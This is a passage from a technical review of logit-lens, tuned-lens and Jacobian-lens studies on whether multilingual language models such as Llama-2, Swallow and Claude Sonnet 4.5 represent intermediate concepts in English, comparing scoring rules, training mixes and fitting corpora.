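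Tamo and colleagues used their readings to choose which layers to train further. They tested Qwen on non-English questions with English instructions. Training only the last two layers raised the share of answers in the right language from 8% to nearly 100%, and accuracy from 61% to 74%. Training randomly chosen layers also raised the share to 98%, but accuracy fell to under 2%. These results are good evidence that changing the last layers is enough to correct the output language, but weaker evidence that the classifier's labels are right, especially in the middle layers.

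Bayazit and colleagues avoid the problem of mismatched pieces by generating a short continuation from the intermediate layer and classifying its language. The logit lens gave much more probability to English with this method than with first-token scoring, but they used the two methods on different prompts.

Qian and Scherrer warn that language identification may be unreliable on single short outputs in closely related languages, and longer outputs can also be hard to classify. When they asked a Gemma model to translate from English into Kashmiri, their classifier identified 91.8% of the translations as Hindi. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the model wrote Hindi or the classifier mislabeled Kashmiri, and they left this comparison out of their analysis of when the output language switches.

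### Small probabilities that become large shares

Language scores often appear as shares that add up to 100%. Suppose that after some layer the tokens for the English answer hold 2% of the probability and those for the French answer hold 1%. If we compare only these two languages, we divide each number by their 3% total and get 67% English and 33% French. A layer with 60% for English and 30% for French gives the same shares. The shares don't show that in the first case 97% of the probability was on other tokens.

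In an early layer, the result can be meaningless. If all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary were equally likely, the eight starting tokens listed for "flower" would have a total probability of 0.025%, and the two for 花 about 0.006%. After normalising over these two languages, English would have 80% of the probability, only because we listed four times as many tokens for the English word.

Wendler and colleagues avoid this by reporting the probabilities without normalising them, and they note that the sum is generally below 1. Bayazit and colleagues normalise first-token scores when they need a distribution over languages. They found that with 21 candidate languages instead of 9, the leading language generally had a smaller share and more often differed from the prompt's language. An equal split gives each language 11% with 9 candidates and 5% with 21, so an English share of 20% is about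 twice an equal share with 9 candidates and about four times an equal share with 21.

To make an English share interpretable, a paper should state:

- the rule, including the word lists or the classifier
- the candidate languages, and how the rule treats tokens that fit more than one
- the total probability of all candidates at each layer, before normalisation
- any threshold, and whether it applies to single tokens or to sums
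- how many of the answers are single tokens in each language
- the score that a flat distribution would produce

With first-token scoring, most of this fits into a sentence or two per layer, such as "After layer 12, 2% of the probability was on tokens that can begin only the English answer, 1% on tokens that can begin only the French answer, 0.5% on tokens that can begin either, and 96.5% on tokens that can begin neither."

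## What the readout shows under non-English prompts

Language models often do better on a question in another language if they first translate it into English. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues tested whether Llama-2 does something similar internally without being told to. Most work since then builds on their experiment, and later studies found that the result depends on the model and even on the kind of word.

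### Three tasks for Llama-2

The experiment ran three tasks on all three sizes of Llama-2. In the translation task, the model gets four words with their translations and then a fifth word to translate, as in the flower prompt. In the repetition task, the model only has to copy a word after seeing four Chinese words twice each and then 花 once. In the cloze task, the model gets two solved examples and then has to find the word that fits a description, such as something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

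For Chinese answers, Wendler and colleagues used 353 translation prompts, with source words in German, French and Russian, and 139 prompts for each of the other two tasks. They also ran the tasks with German, French and Russian answers.

On translation and cloze prompts, the average probabilities followed the same course in all three sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English translation had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and shot up in the last five layers. For translation into Chinese in the 70-billion-parameter model, the paper distinguishes three phases:

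| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

English therefore leads for about thirty layers. The paper shows the size of this lead only as curves. An entropy of 14 bits means the distribution is almost flat, while 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens. The English lead in the middle layers is thus unlikely to be an artefact of comparing two tiny probabilities.

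The tendency for English to come first was weaker in the repetition task. With Chinese words, the Chinese token rose together with the English one or faster. With German, French and Russian words, English still came first, but the target language rose earlier than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that English appears even when the task is to copy a word because the model first has to identify the task as copying.

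The tasks produced the same pattern in Chinese on Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. They were also run in Estonian on the smallest Llama-2. In translation, the English word again became probable before the Estonian one. In copying, the Estonian word was already more probable than the English one in the middle layers. The cloze task was too hard for the model, and the correct Estonian word ended with a probability of 0%. It had been slightly more probable in the middle layers, where the lens mostly decoded English.

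To see more than two words at a time, Wendler and colleagues also drew a map of hidden states and tokens. A token lies close to a state on the map if the lens gives that token a high probability at that state. The English and Chinese answers formed separate clusters, and for German-to-Chinese prompts, the states passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The map is a good summary, but its distances come from the lens, so it does not independently confirm the lens's results.

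### Token energy

A confident readout does not mean that the hidden state looks much like a token. Wendler and colleagues introduced token energy to measure how close a state is to the rows of the unembedding matrix overall. They take the cosine between the state $h$ and each token's row $u_t$, square it and average over the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary. Then they divide by the same average for the rows among themselves:

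$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

A state with an energy of 100% is as close to the rows as a typical row is to the others. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as Chinese replaced English in the readout.

Entropy and energy are both low in the middle layers, which is possible because the vectors are long enough for a small cosine to produce a large logit. In this model, normalised states have a length of about 90 and the rows of the unembedding matrix have a length of about 1.5, so a cosine of only 0.1 produces a logit of about 14. If all the other tokens had a logit of 0, this token would get a probability of about 97%, even though the state points 84 degrees away from the token's row.

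When the lens shows "flower" with high confidence, most of the hidden state may still be unrelated to any token. It could contain the context or the language of the answer, for example. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The lens alone is not enough to confirm this.

### Content words and function words

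Nearly all the words in the Llama-2 experiment were nouns, and each prompt had one correct answer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English equivalents for "du" and "le".

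To see whether this holds generally, Schut and colleagues had each of four models write 720 sentences. They labelled every word by part of speech and checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers. The equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared, but those of prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. They do not make the same claim for Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B.

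For Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared in the readout for 71% of all words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. A word counts even if its English equivalent appears only briefly, so the 71% doesn't mean that English had 71% of the probability in any layer.

The tokenizer probably doesn't explain the gap between Gemma and Aya. Both split the Mandarin words in the study's word list into a similar number of tokens, 1.41 and 1.47 on average. Training data is a more likely explanation, since Schut and colleagues list English as Gemma's only main training language and 23 languages for Aya. But Mixtral and Llama also differ from each other, even though French and German are main training languages for both. Schut and colleagues suggest that model size may also matter.

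The contrast between content words and function words could partly come from the matching. "Lac" has one obvious English equivalent, "lake", but "du" can correspond to "of the", "some" or no English word, so a program that looks for equivalents will match "lac" more easily. Words like "water", which is the same in Dutch and English, are also a problem. Schut and colleagues mark these separately in their plots.

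An English token may also correspond to a word further ahead. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own vegetables, the lens showed "growing" several positions before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken". If we compare each English token only with the next word, we may dismiss such a token as noise.

### Steering with English sentences

Schut and colleagues also tested whether English representations can change what a model writes in another language. They added steering vectors to the model's hidden states while it generated text. A simple steering vector is the hidden state for "love" minus the hidden state for "hate", which should make the output more loving.

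Their dataset contains 72 topic words, such as "animal", with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts per word in each of five languages. They computed one vector for each topic and language from the example sentences, and used another vector to push the output towards the desired language. They counted an attempt as successful if the generated sentence contained the topic word and was not nonsense or stuttering.

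Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even for output in other languages. For example, an English vector was usually better than a French one for getting a French sentence about animals. If the models represented topics the same way in every language, we would expect vectors from all five languages to work about equally well.

This is stronger evidence than decoded tokens, because the intervention changed the output. It still doesn't show that a model passes through English when nobody steers it. English vectors may simply be cleaner, because the models were trained on far more English and English topic words are split into fewer tokens. In Mixtral, topic words average 1.3 tokens in English and 3.5 in Mandarin. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were also fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers. Schut and colleagues mention another study in which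 English vectors did only as well as target-language vectors, or slightly better.

### Models with more Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic in training

If English leads because it dominates the training data, changing the mix of languages in that data should change the readout. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, which each have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

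The words in this study are spelled differently in Chinese and Japanese. For example, "principle" is 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese. Zhong and colleagues score the whole word, as Lim and colleagues do, but don't correct for length.

When the answer was Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers favoured English, Swallow's gave noticeable probability to both languages, and LLM-jp's favoured Japanese, with English almost absent on repetition and cloze prompts. LLM-jp's middle layers also favoured Japanese when the answer was Chinese, but favoured English when it was French. This suggests that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language, though characters shared by Chinese and Japanese, as in 原则 and 原則, may have slightly raised the probability of Japanese.

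The follow-up *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, the researchers tested one adapted model, like Swallow, and one bilingual or multilingual model trained from scratch. On cloze prompts in that language, the adapted models showed both the prompt's language and English, but most relied mainly on English. The models trained from scratch mostly used the prompt's language, though the French model Lucie sometimes gave English words a higher probability. The researchers attribute this to words that exist in both languages.

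The models trained from scratch are called "balanced", but the training mix of Jais, the Arabic model, was 59% English and only 29% Arabic. A language apparently doesn't need to make up half of the training data to appear in the middle layers.

When the from-scratch models translated, the readout often favoured first the main language closer to the source, then the main language closer to the target, and finally the target language itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade".

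Aya-23 was trained on a more even mix of languages. When its 8-billion-parameter version translated from English into Chinese, Trinley and colleagues found several languages in layers 20 to 27 of 32, but English was still the strongest. In Llama-3.1-8B, English dominated until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, an adaptation of Llama-2, Chinese dominated across most layers, so further training can replace English as the dominant language in the readout, at least in some models and tasks.

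English was also the source language in these examples, so some of the English tokens may come from the prompt. In the more informative analysis of all 54 translation tasks, the probability across layers changed significantly for 12 of the 13 languages tested when the language was the target, but for only 7 when it was the source. The language of the answer therefore seems to influence the middle layers more than the language of the word to be translated.

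The last step from English to the target language may be fairly simple. Zhong and colleagues (2024) used 30 pairs of English and Japanese words to calculate the average difference between Swallow's hidden states after layers 26 and 40. At layer 26, the top-ranked tokens were usually English. Adding the average difference to these states made the top-ranked tokens Japanese, so one fixed vector could reproduce much of what fourteen layers did to these words.

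### When the middle layers favour a different answer

In the examples so far, the English token was a translation of the final answer. Sometimes the top prediction in the middle layers has a different meaning. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. The correct answer is April, the fourth month. In the middle layers, "nine" was more probable, which fits American schools, and "four" appeared only in later layers. The wrong answer appeared in a single layer in Swallow and did not appear in LLM-jp.

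For the 2025 study, Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions of this kind. They asked each model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and recorded its answers. Then they asked about "our country" in Japanese and tracked the probabilities of both answers. In Llama-2, the American answer was more probable in most of the middle layers. In Swallow and LLM-jp, the Japanese answer was more probable from earlier layers on.

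The curves could partly show the usual preference for English words rather than a cultural bias inside Llama-2, because the scoring mixes culture with language. The American answers are recorded in English and the Japanese ones in Japanese. If a middle layer favoured "Fuji" in Latin letters as Japan's highest mountain, neither score would increase.

A single example can distinguish a wrong answer from a failure to switch languages if the wrong answer is in Japanese. When asked for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 gave 英語 ("English") as its final answer, so it had switched to Japanese but still answered incorrectly.

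### Larger models and the prompt's language

Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern in all sizes of Llama-2, but size seems to matter in newer model families. Lim and colleagues ran their multiple-choice comparison on three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

In the smaller models (Gemma 2B and 9B, Qwen 3B), the readout favoured the prompt's language in the early layers, English in the middle layers, and the prompt's language again at the end. The larger models tended to favour the prompt's language by the intermediate layers, and Gemma 27B did so from layer 22 on. The paper reports the corresponding change at layer 4 for Qwen 7B and layer 40 for Qwen 32B. These layer numbers are approximate because the researchers read only every fourth layer. The trend with model size isn't smooth either, since Qwen 7B switches far earlier than Qwen 32B.

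Lim and colleagues found signs that a model answers less well when it works in the user's own language. They define the consistency between two languages as the rank correlation between the model's orderings of the answer choices when it gets the same questions in both. They also measure transfer, the share of questions answered correctly in one language that the model also answers correctly in another. If a model answers 60 questions correctly in English and 45 of these also in Swahili, the transfer from English to Swahili is 75%.

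Across languages, consistency tended to be lower where the model favoured the prompt's language more strongly. The correlation was −0.9 for all three Qwen models on common-sense questions in ten languages, but on reading questions in 122 languages it was −0.4 for the smallest model, −0.2 for the middle one and 0.0 for the largest. I put more weight on the test with 122 languages. The amount of training text in each language could also affect both the readout and the consistency.

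A steering experiment gives some causal support. For each language, Lim and colleagues calculated the average difference between the hidden states for English questions and for their translations. Adding this vector to the hidden states made the answers more similar to the English ones and improved the performance of smaller models. Subtracting it made the answers less similar and clearly reduced performance. Together with the topic vectors of Schut and colleagues, this suggests that representations close to English are useful for tasks in other languages. It does not establish whether the decoded English words themselves play any part.

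### The first token of Japanese reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model to reason in Japanese and applied the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning.

The study compares three models with 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3, a Swallow model based on Qwen-3 with further training on Japanese text, and CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai trained from the Swallow model, partly with rewards for reasoning in Japanese. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions in English, CAT-Thinking always reasoned in Japanese and the other two never did. On a Japanese version, 73% of Swallow's reasoning texts and 34% of Qwen-3's contained Japanese. This measure is lenient, since it counts any text with at least one character of hiragana,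 a script specific to Japanese.

Because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, Jinnai sorts the decoded tokens only into English and non-English. On the English questions, Qwen-3 moved towards English tokens in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. The curves for Swallow and CAT-Thinking were similar until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. When Jinnai inspected CAT-Thinking's tokens by hand, they seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers on, whereas the other models showed many Chinese tokens.

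Jinnai concludes that the change is not just a surface effect. To me, the similar curves suggest only that the further training on Japanese text changed a large part of the network, while the rewards mainly changed the last few layers. The Japanese text was essential. When Jinnai tried the same kind of reward training on Qwen-3 directly, only 3.1% of the reasoning texts contained Japanese after 15,000 steps, while the Swallow-based model reached 100% within a few hundred.

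The first token is also a poor guide to the language of the reasoning as a whole. On GPQA, CAT-Thinking begins 99.6% of its reasoning texts by asking whether it is allowed to solve the problem, so at this position the lens mostly decodes the start of a stock phrase. Jinnai suspects that the model learned this habit because the training required a minimum length. Reading later positions, where the model works on the question, would be a better test.

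### Comparing the studies

The table gives one or two models from each study. "Switch" means the layer from which the language of the answer leads.

| Study and model | Training mix | Task | Scoring rule | Leading language in the middle layers | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues: Llama-2-70B | 89.7% English | translation into Chinese | first token of the answer | English | about layer 71 of 80 |
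| Schut and colleagues: Llama-3.1-70B | about 8% multilingual | free sentences | English equivalent in the decoded layers | English for many content words | not given |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2024: Swallow-13B | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese | Japanese cloze | product over all tokens | English and Japanese | not given |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2024: LLM-jp-13B | half English, half Japanese | Japanese cloze | product over all tokens | Japanese | none from English |
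| Zhong and colleagues, 2025: Lucie-7B | 33% English, 32% French | French cloze | product over all tokens | French, sometimes English | not given |
| Trinley and colleagues: Aya-23-8B | balanced, 23 languages | English to Chinese | sum over synonyms, with a threshold | English, alongside others | not given |
| Lim and colleagues: Gemma-2-27B | mainly English | multiple choice | whole answer, corrected for length | prompt's language | layer 22 |
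| Jinnai: CAT-Thinking-8B | Qwen-3, then Japanese text and rewards | start of reasoning on English questions | English or non-English among the top tokens | Japanese, judging by inspection | not given |

The comparison between Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp is the best evidence that training data matters, because the size, tasks and scoring rule are the same. Comparisons between rows from different studies are much weaker evidence. Gemma-2-27B, for example, favours the prompt's language despite its mostly English training, but this could be due to its size, the multiple-choice prompts or the different scoring rule.

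Most of these models are old. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Aya-23 from 2024. Even Jinnai's 2026 study builds on a 2025 Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters. We should be careful with general claims that language models "think in English", especially since the English lead was already weaker in some of the 2024 models.

The leading commercial models are missing because their weights are not public. Logits from the last layer would not replace readouts from earlier layers, since in Llama-2 the Chinese answer had already overtaken the English one by the last layer.

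## How fitted lenses change which language appears

Most of the results above come from the plain logit lens, which decodes every layer with a matrix trained to decode the last one. A fitted lens first applies a transformation, estimated from a text corpus, that makes the hidden state suit this matrix better. On the same prompt, a fitted lens can show a Chinese word where the plain lens shows an English one, and two fitted lenses can also give different results.

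### The mismatch between middle layers and the output layer

The plain lens treats the updates of all later layers as zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this is a problem if the updates are far from zero on average. The output layer was trained on vectors that include this average, which an earlier state lacks.

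The directions can change too. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of Pythia-12B's hidden states, which describe how the numbers in a state vary together, across layers. Two numbers with very large variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Even without them, the matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were. The direction that represents "flower" in one layer may therefore be different twenty layers later.

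This mismatch biases the readout. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability over a large sample of text as the model's final output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the plain lens's averages and the final output's was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the output averages of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits. The plain lens thus gave some tokens too much probability and others too little on text of every kind.

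Belrose and colleagues did not sort the overrated tokens by language. If the lens overrated English tokens as a group, the right English word could rank above the right Chinese word on prompt after prompt. Overrating "flower" alone would not explain why the lens shows "flower" on the flower prompt and another fitting English word on the next.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects each layer $j$ with an affine map, which consists of a matrix $A_j$ and a constant vector $b_j$:

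$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(A_j h + b_j)\right)$$

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only $A_j$ and $b_j$, so that the lens distribution $p_j$ comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p_m$:

$$\min_{A_j,\, b_j} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p_m(t) \log \frac{p_m(t)}{p_j(t)}\right]$$

The sum is the KL divergence for one token position, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the fitting corpus. Training starts with the identity matrix and a zero vector, so the tuned lens initially matches the plain one. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65.5 million tokens.

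This objective doesn't reward the lens for showing what a layer contains. In the earlier example with three tokens, the normalised state (2, 1) gave "flower" 69%, and later layers changed it to (1, 2), which gave 花 71%. Suppose the later layers add the same (−1, 1) on every prompt in the fitting corpus. A tuned lens with $A_j$ as the identity and $b_j = (-1, 1)$ then matches the final output perfectly. It shows 花 at 71% for the earlier layer, before the model has made the change. The English word is no longer the top prediction because keeping it there would make the lens match the final output less closely.

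A real model can come close to this. Zhong and colleagues used a fixed vector to turn Swallow's English top tokens into Japanese ones. A tuned lens fitted on translation prompts could learn that vector as its $b_j$. A lens fitted on mostly English text would be unlikely to learn it, because the final tokens would also be English.

Belrose and colleagues fitted their lenses on held-out pretraining data where they could get it. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, they instead used the Pile, which is mostly English. That lens was therefore trained to map BLOOM's middle layers to mostly English output, and the same mapping may not suit Arabic or Chinese.

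The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the plain lens at every layer of the Pythia models. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA-13B. On conversations about helpful and harmless answers, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, so a chat model may not need a new lens. However, these tests measure how well the lens predicts the model's output. A lens that does this well can hide whether a state favoured an English word before the Chinese answer emerged.

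### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic designed to show words that a model might output at some point, whether or not it ever does. The lens measures how a small change to an intermediate state would alter the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones.

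The Jacobian matrix contains these effects as derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the intermediate state. The lens uses the average over many prompts and positions:

$$J_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, i,\, k \geq i}\left[\frac{\partial h_k^{(m)}}{\partial h_i^{(j)}}\right]$$

Here $i$ is the position of the intermediate state and $k$ the position of the final state. Applying the average matrix to a hidden state and decoding the result gives

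$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_j h)\right)$$

If $J_j$ is the identity matrix, this is again the plain logit lens. The standard corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's main model, the researchers differentiate the second-to-last layer's states because including the last layer sometimes made the readout noisier.

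The average is supposed to separate a general tendency from the effects of one prompt. On a single prompt, strengthening "France" might mainly make "Paris" more likely, because the prompt calls for a capital city. Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the tendency to output "France".

The three-token example shows how the two fitted lenses differ. If the later layers add (−1, 1) to every state, a small change to the earlier state produces the same change at the end, so the Jacobian is the identity. The Jacobian lens therefore shows "flower" at 69%, while the tuned lens shows 花 at 71%. More generally, the tuned lens can include whatever the later layers usually add, along with anything that tends to follow from the state, while the Jacobian lens leaves out additions that do not depend on the state.

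*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, tested the open 34-layer model Gemma-3-4b on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the plain lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" was already the top token in layers 22 to 24, although it would be an odd next word in that sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the plain, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, one of them multilingual. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on every set, and it beat the plain lens by a wide margin on the multilingual prompts. The tuned lens did worst overall. But when the test was to predict the model's next token, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the plain one through most of the network.

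In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens had a matrix close to the identity and got nearly all of its advantage over the plain lens from the constant vector $b_j$, which is the same for every input. If Pythia's tuned lens behaves like Claude's, the common words that Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers may come largely from that lens's constant vector rather than from the hidden states.

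### English words on a Chinese prompt

In their multilingual example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens showed "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside 大. The plain logit lens gave a similar sequence, with "opposite" first and then "big" or "large". The tuned lens showed 大 without these earlier steps, and "big" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

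The Jacobian lens defines a direction in the hidden state for every token. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "big" and "bigger" directions with those of "long" and "longer" and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents the language it has to answer in.

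The swap is good evidence that these directions affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they are specifically English. The unembedding rows for "big" and 大 are probably similar because the words mean the same thing, so swapping "big" for "long" may also swap part of 大 for 长. English rows could also have larger norms on average because English tokens occur more often, which would rank them higher even if the state favoured neither language.

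A similar doubt arises for two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changes the answer from 8 to 6, but perhaps only because the spider direction already contains some "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. Comparing the depths at which swaps of "big" and 大 take effect would be equally useful for the Chinese prompt.

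Another experiment used passages whose language was evident but never named. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. Replacing the Spanish direction with the French one changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the language and author answers but hardly affected the continuations. The lens can therefore show a language name prominently even when the model does not need it for the task.

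The lens also misses much of the hidden state. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. In the layers that Gurnee and colleagues measured, the most active token directions never explained more than 10% of the variation between states. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether these were noise or content they did not recognise. The lens is therefore better at suggesting what a model may be computing than at confirming it.

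### The same hidden states with English and Chinese lenses

The matrix $J_j$ would be the same for every corpus if the later layers treated all texts alike. Suppose instead that they leave the state in our example unchanged on English text but exchange its two numbers on Chinese text. We can then decode the same state, (2, 1), with three Jacobian lenses:

| Fitting corpus | State after the map | flower | 花 |
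|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1) | 69% | 25% |
| half English, half Chinese | (1.5, 1.5) | 47% | 47% |
| Chinese | (1, 2) | 26% | 71% |

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tested whether this happens in real models. For both Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, they fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. They applied both lenses to the same hidden states, from the last position of 80 prompts at four layers. In Ministral, they also fitted a second lens for each language on different texts, to see how much the tokens change when only the sample of texts changes.

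The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens. The first layer number in each heading is for Qwen and the second for Ministral.

| Lenses compared | Layer 21 / 22 | Layer 24 / 26 | Layer 26 / 28 | Layer 29 / 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English and Chinese Jacobian | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen: English and German Jacobian | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen: English and Chinese ridge | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
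| Qwen: English Jacobian and English ridge | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral: English and Chinese Jacobian | 100% | 85% | 66–70% | 64–65% |
| Ministral: two English Jacobian | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral: two Chinese Jacobian | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The clearest results are for Ministral. At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses never gave the same top token, while two lenses for the same language did so on at least 90% of the prompts. Sampling noise cannot explain a gap that large. For Qwen, He and colleagues did not fit a second lens per language, but they repeated the comparison with 300 texts per lens. The English and Chinese lenses still differed on 54% to 79% of the prompts, so having too few texts cannot fully explain the difference.

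The problem also affects the ridge translator, a relative of the tuned lens that estimates its map with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. In the first three layers tested, ridge translators fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed even more often than the Jacobian lenses did. The choice of method matters too, since a Jacobian lens and a ridge translator fitted on the same English corpus gave different top tokens on 92% of the prompts at layer 21.

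The two lenses can give different top tokens in the same language, so He and colleagues recorded which script was most frequent across the layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. For about half the prompts, the language the model seemed to be using therefore depended on the fitting corpus. Prompts whose answers are the same in both languages, such as digits, showed no such difference.

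Gurnee and colleagues describe their fitting corpus only as similar to pretraining data, which for most models is largely English. They found that ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts, and that the variants of the corpus they tried made little difference. But finding a concept is a different test from finding its language. In the antonym example, a lens could reliably detect the idea of bigness and still show the word for it in the language of its corpus.

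### London and 伦敦

One prompt says in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens ranks "London" first and the Chinese lens ranks 伦敦 ("London") first. Both lenses decode the same hidden state, and the language the model is computing in at this layer presumably doesn't depend on which lens we choose.

He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism, or SRP, to find out what such readings have in common. It breaks up each row of the unembedding matrix into a few features from a shared dictionary:

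$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i + r_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{t,i}$ is the weight of that feature in the row for token $t$, and $r_t$ is the part that the features fail to reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, learns the dictionary from the rows. If $\tilde{h}$ is the state after the lens's map and the normalisation, feature $i$ contributes

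$$c_i = z_{t,i} \, (\tilde{h} \cdot d_i)$$

to the token's logit. In an invented example, the rows for "London" and 伦敦 both have a weight of 3 on a feature for the city. "London" also has a weight of 1 on a feature for Latin script, and 伦敦 has the same weight on one for Chinese script. We leave out $\mu$ and $r_t$.

| | City feature in the state | Latin feature | Chinese feature | Logit of "London" | Logit of 伦敦 |
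|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English lens | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Chinese lens | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The top token changes, but in both cases the city feature contributes 6 of the winning token's 7 points. The language depends on a difference of 0.8 points. Both lenses give the same city and differ only in a small component that favours one script.

In the real example, too, the same feature contributes most to both "London" and 伦敦. How often this happens depends on the model. When the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both in 60–61% of cases in Ministral, but only 44% in Qwen. He and colleagues also report higher figures, such as 75% for Qwen at layer 26, but these include prompts where the top tokens were the same.

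Looking only at the largest feature may understate the overlap. For the Qwen cases with different top tokens, the full lists of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Without the largest features it was still 0.44, compared with less than 0.10 for different concepts from the same kind of task. The lenses therefore tend to find related content even when their top tokens are in different languages. But they are still far from interchangeable. Over all prompts, two Ministral lenses for the same language had a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with about 0.70 for an English and a Chinese lens.

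SRP's dictionary does not depend on the lens's fitting corpus, but its training gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts on English passages from WikiText. The features could therefore describe English rows more accurately than Chinese ones. Retraining the dictionary with a different random seed also changes the features, so a particular "London feature" belongs to one dictionary and may not be a unit of the model.

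### What these results leave open

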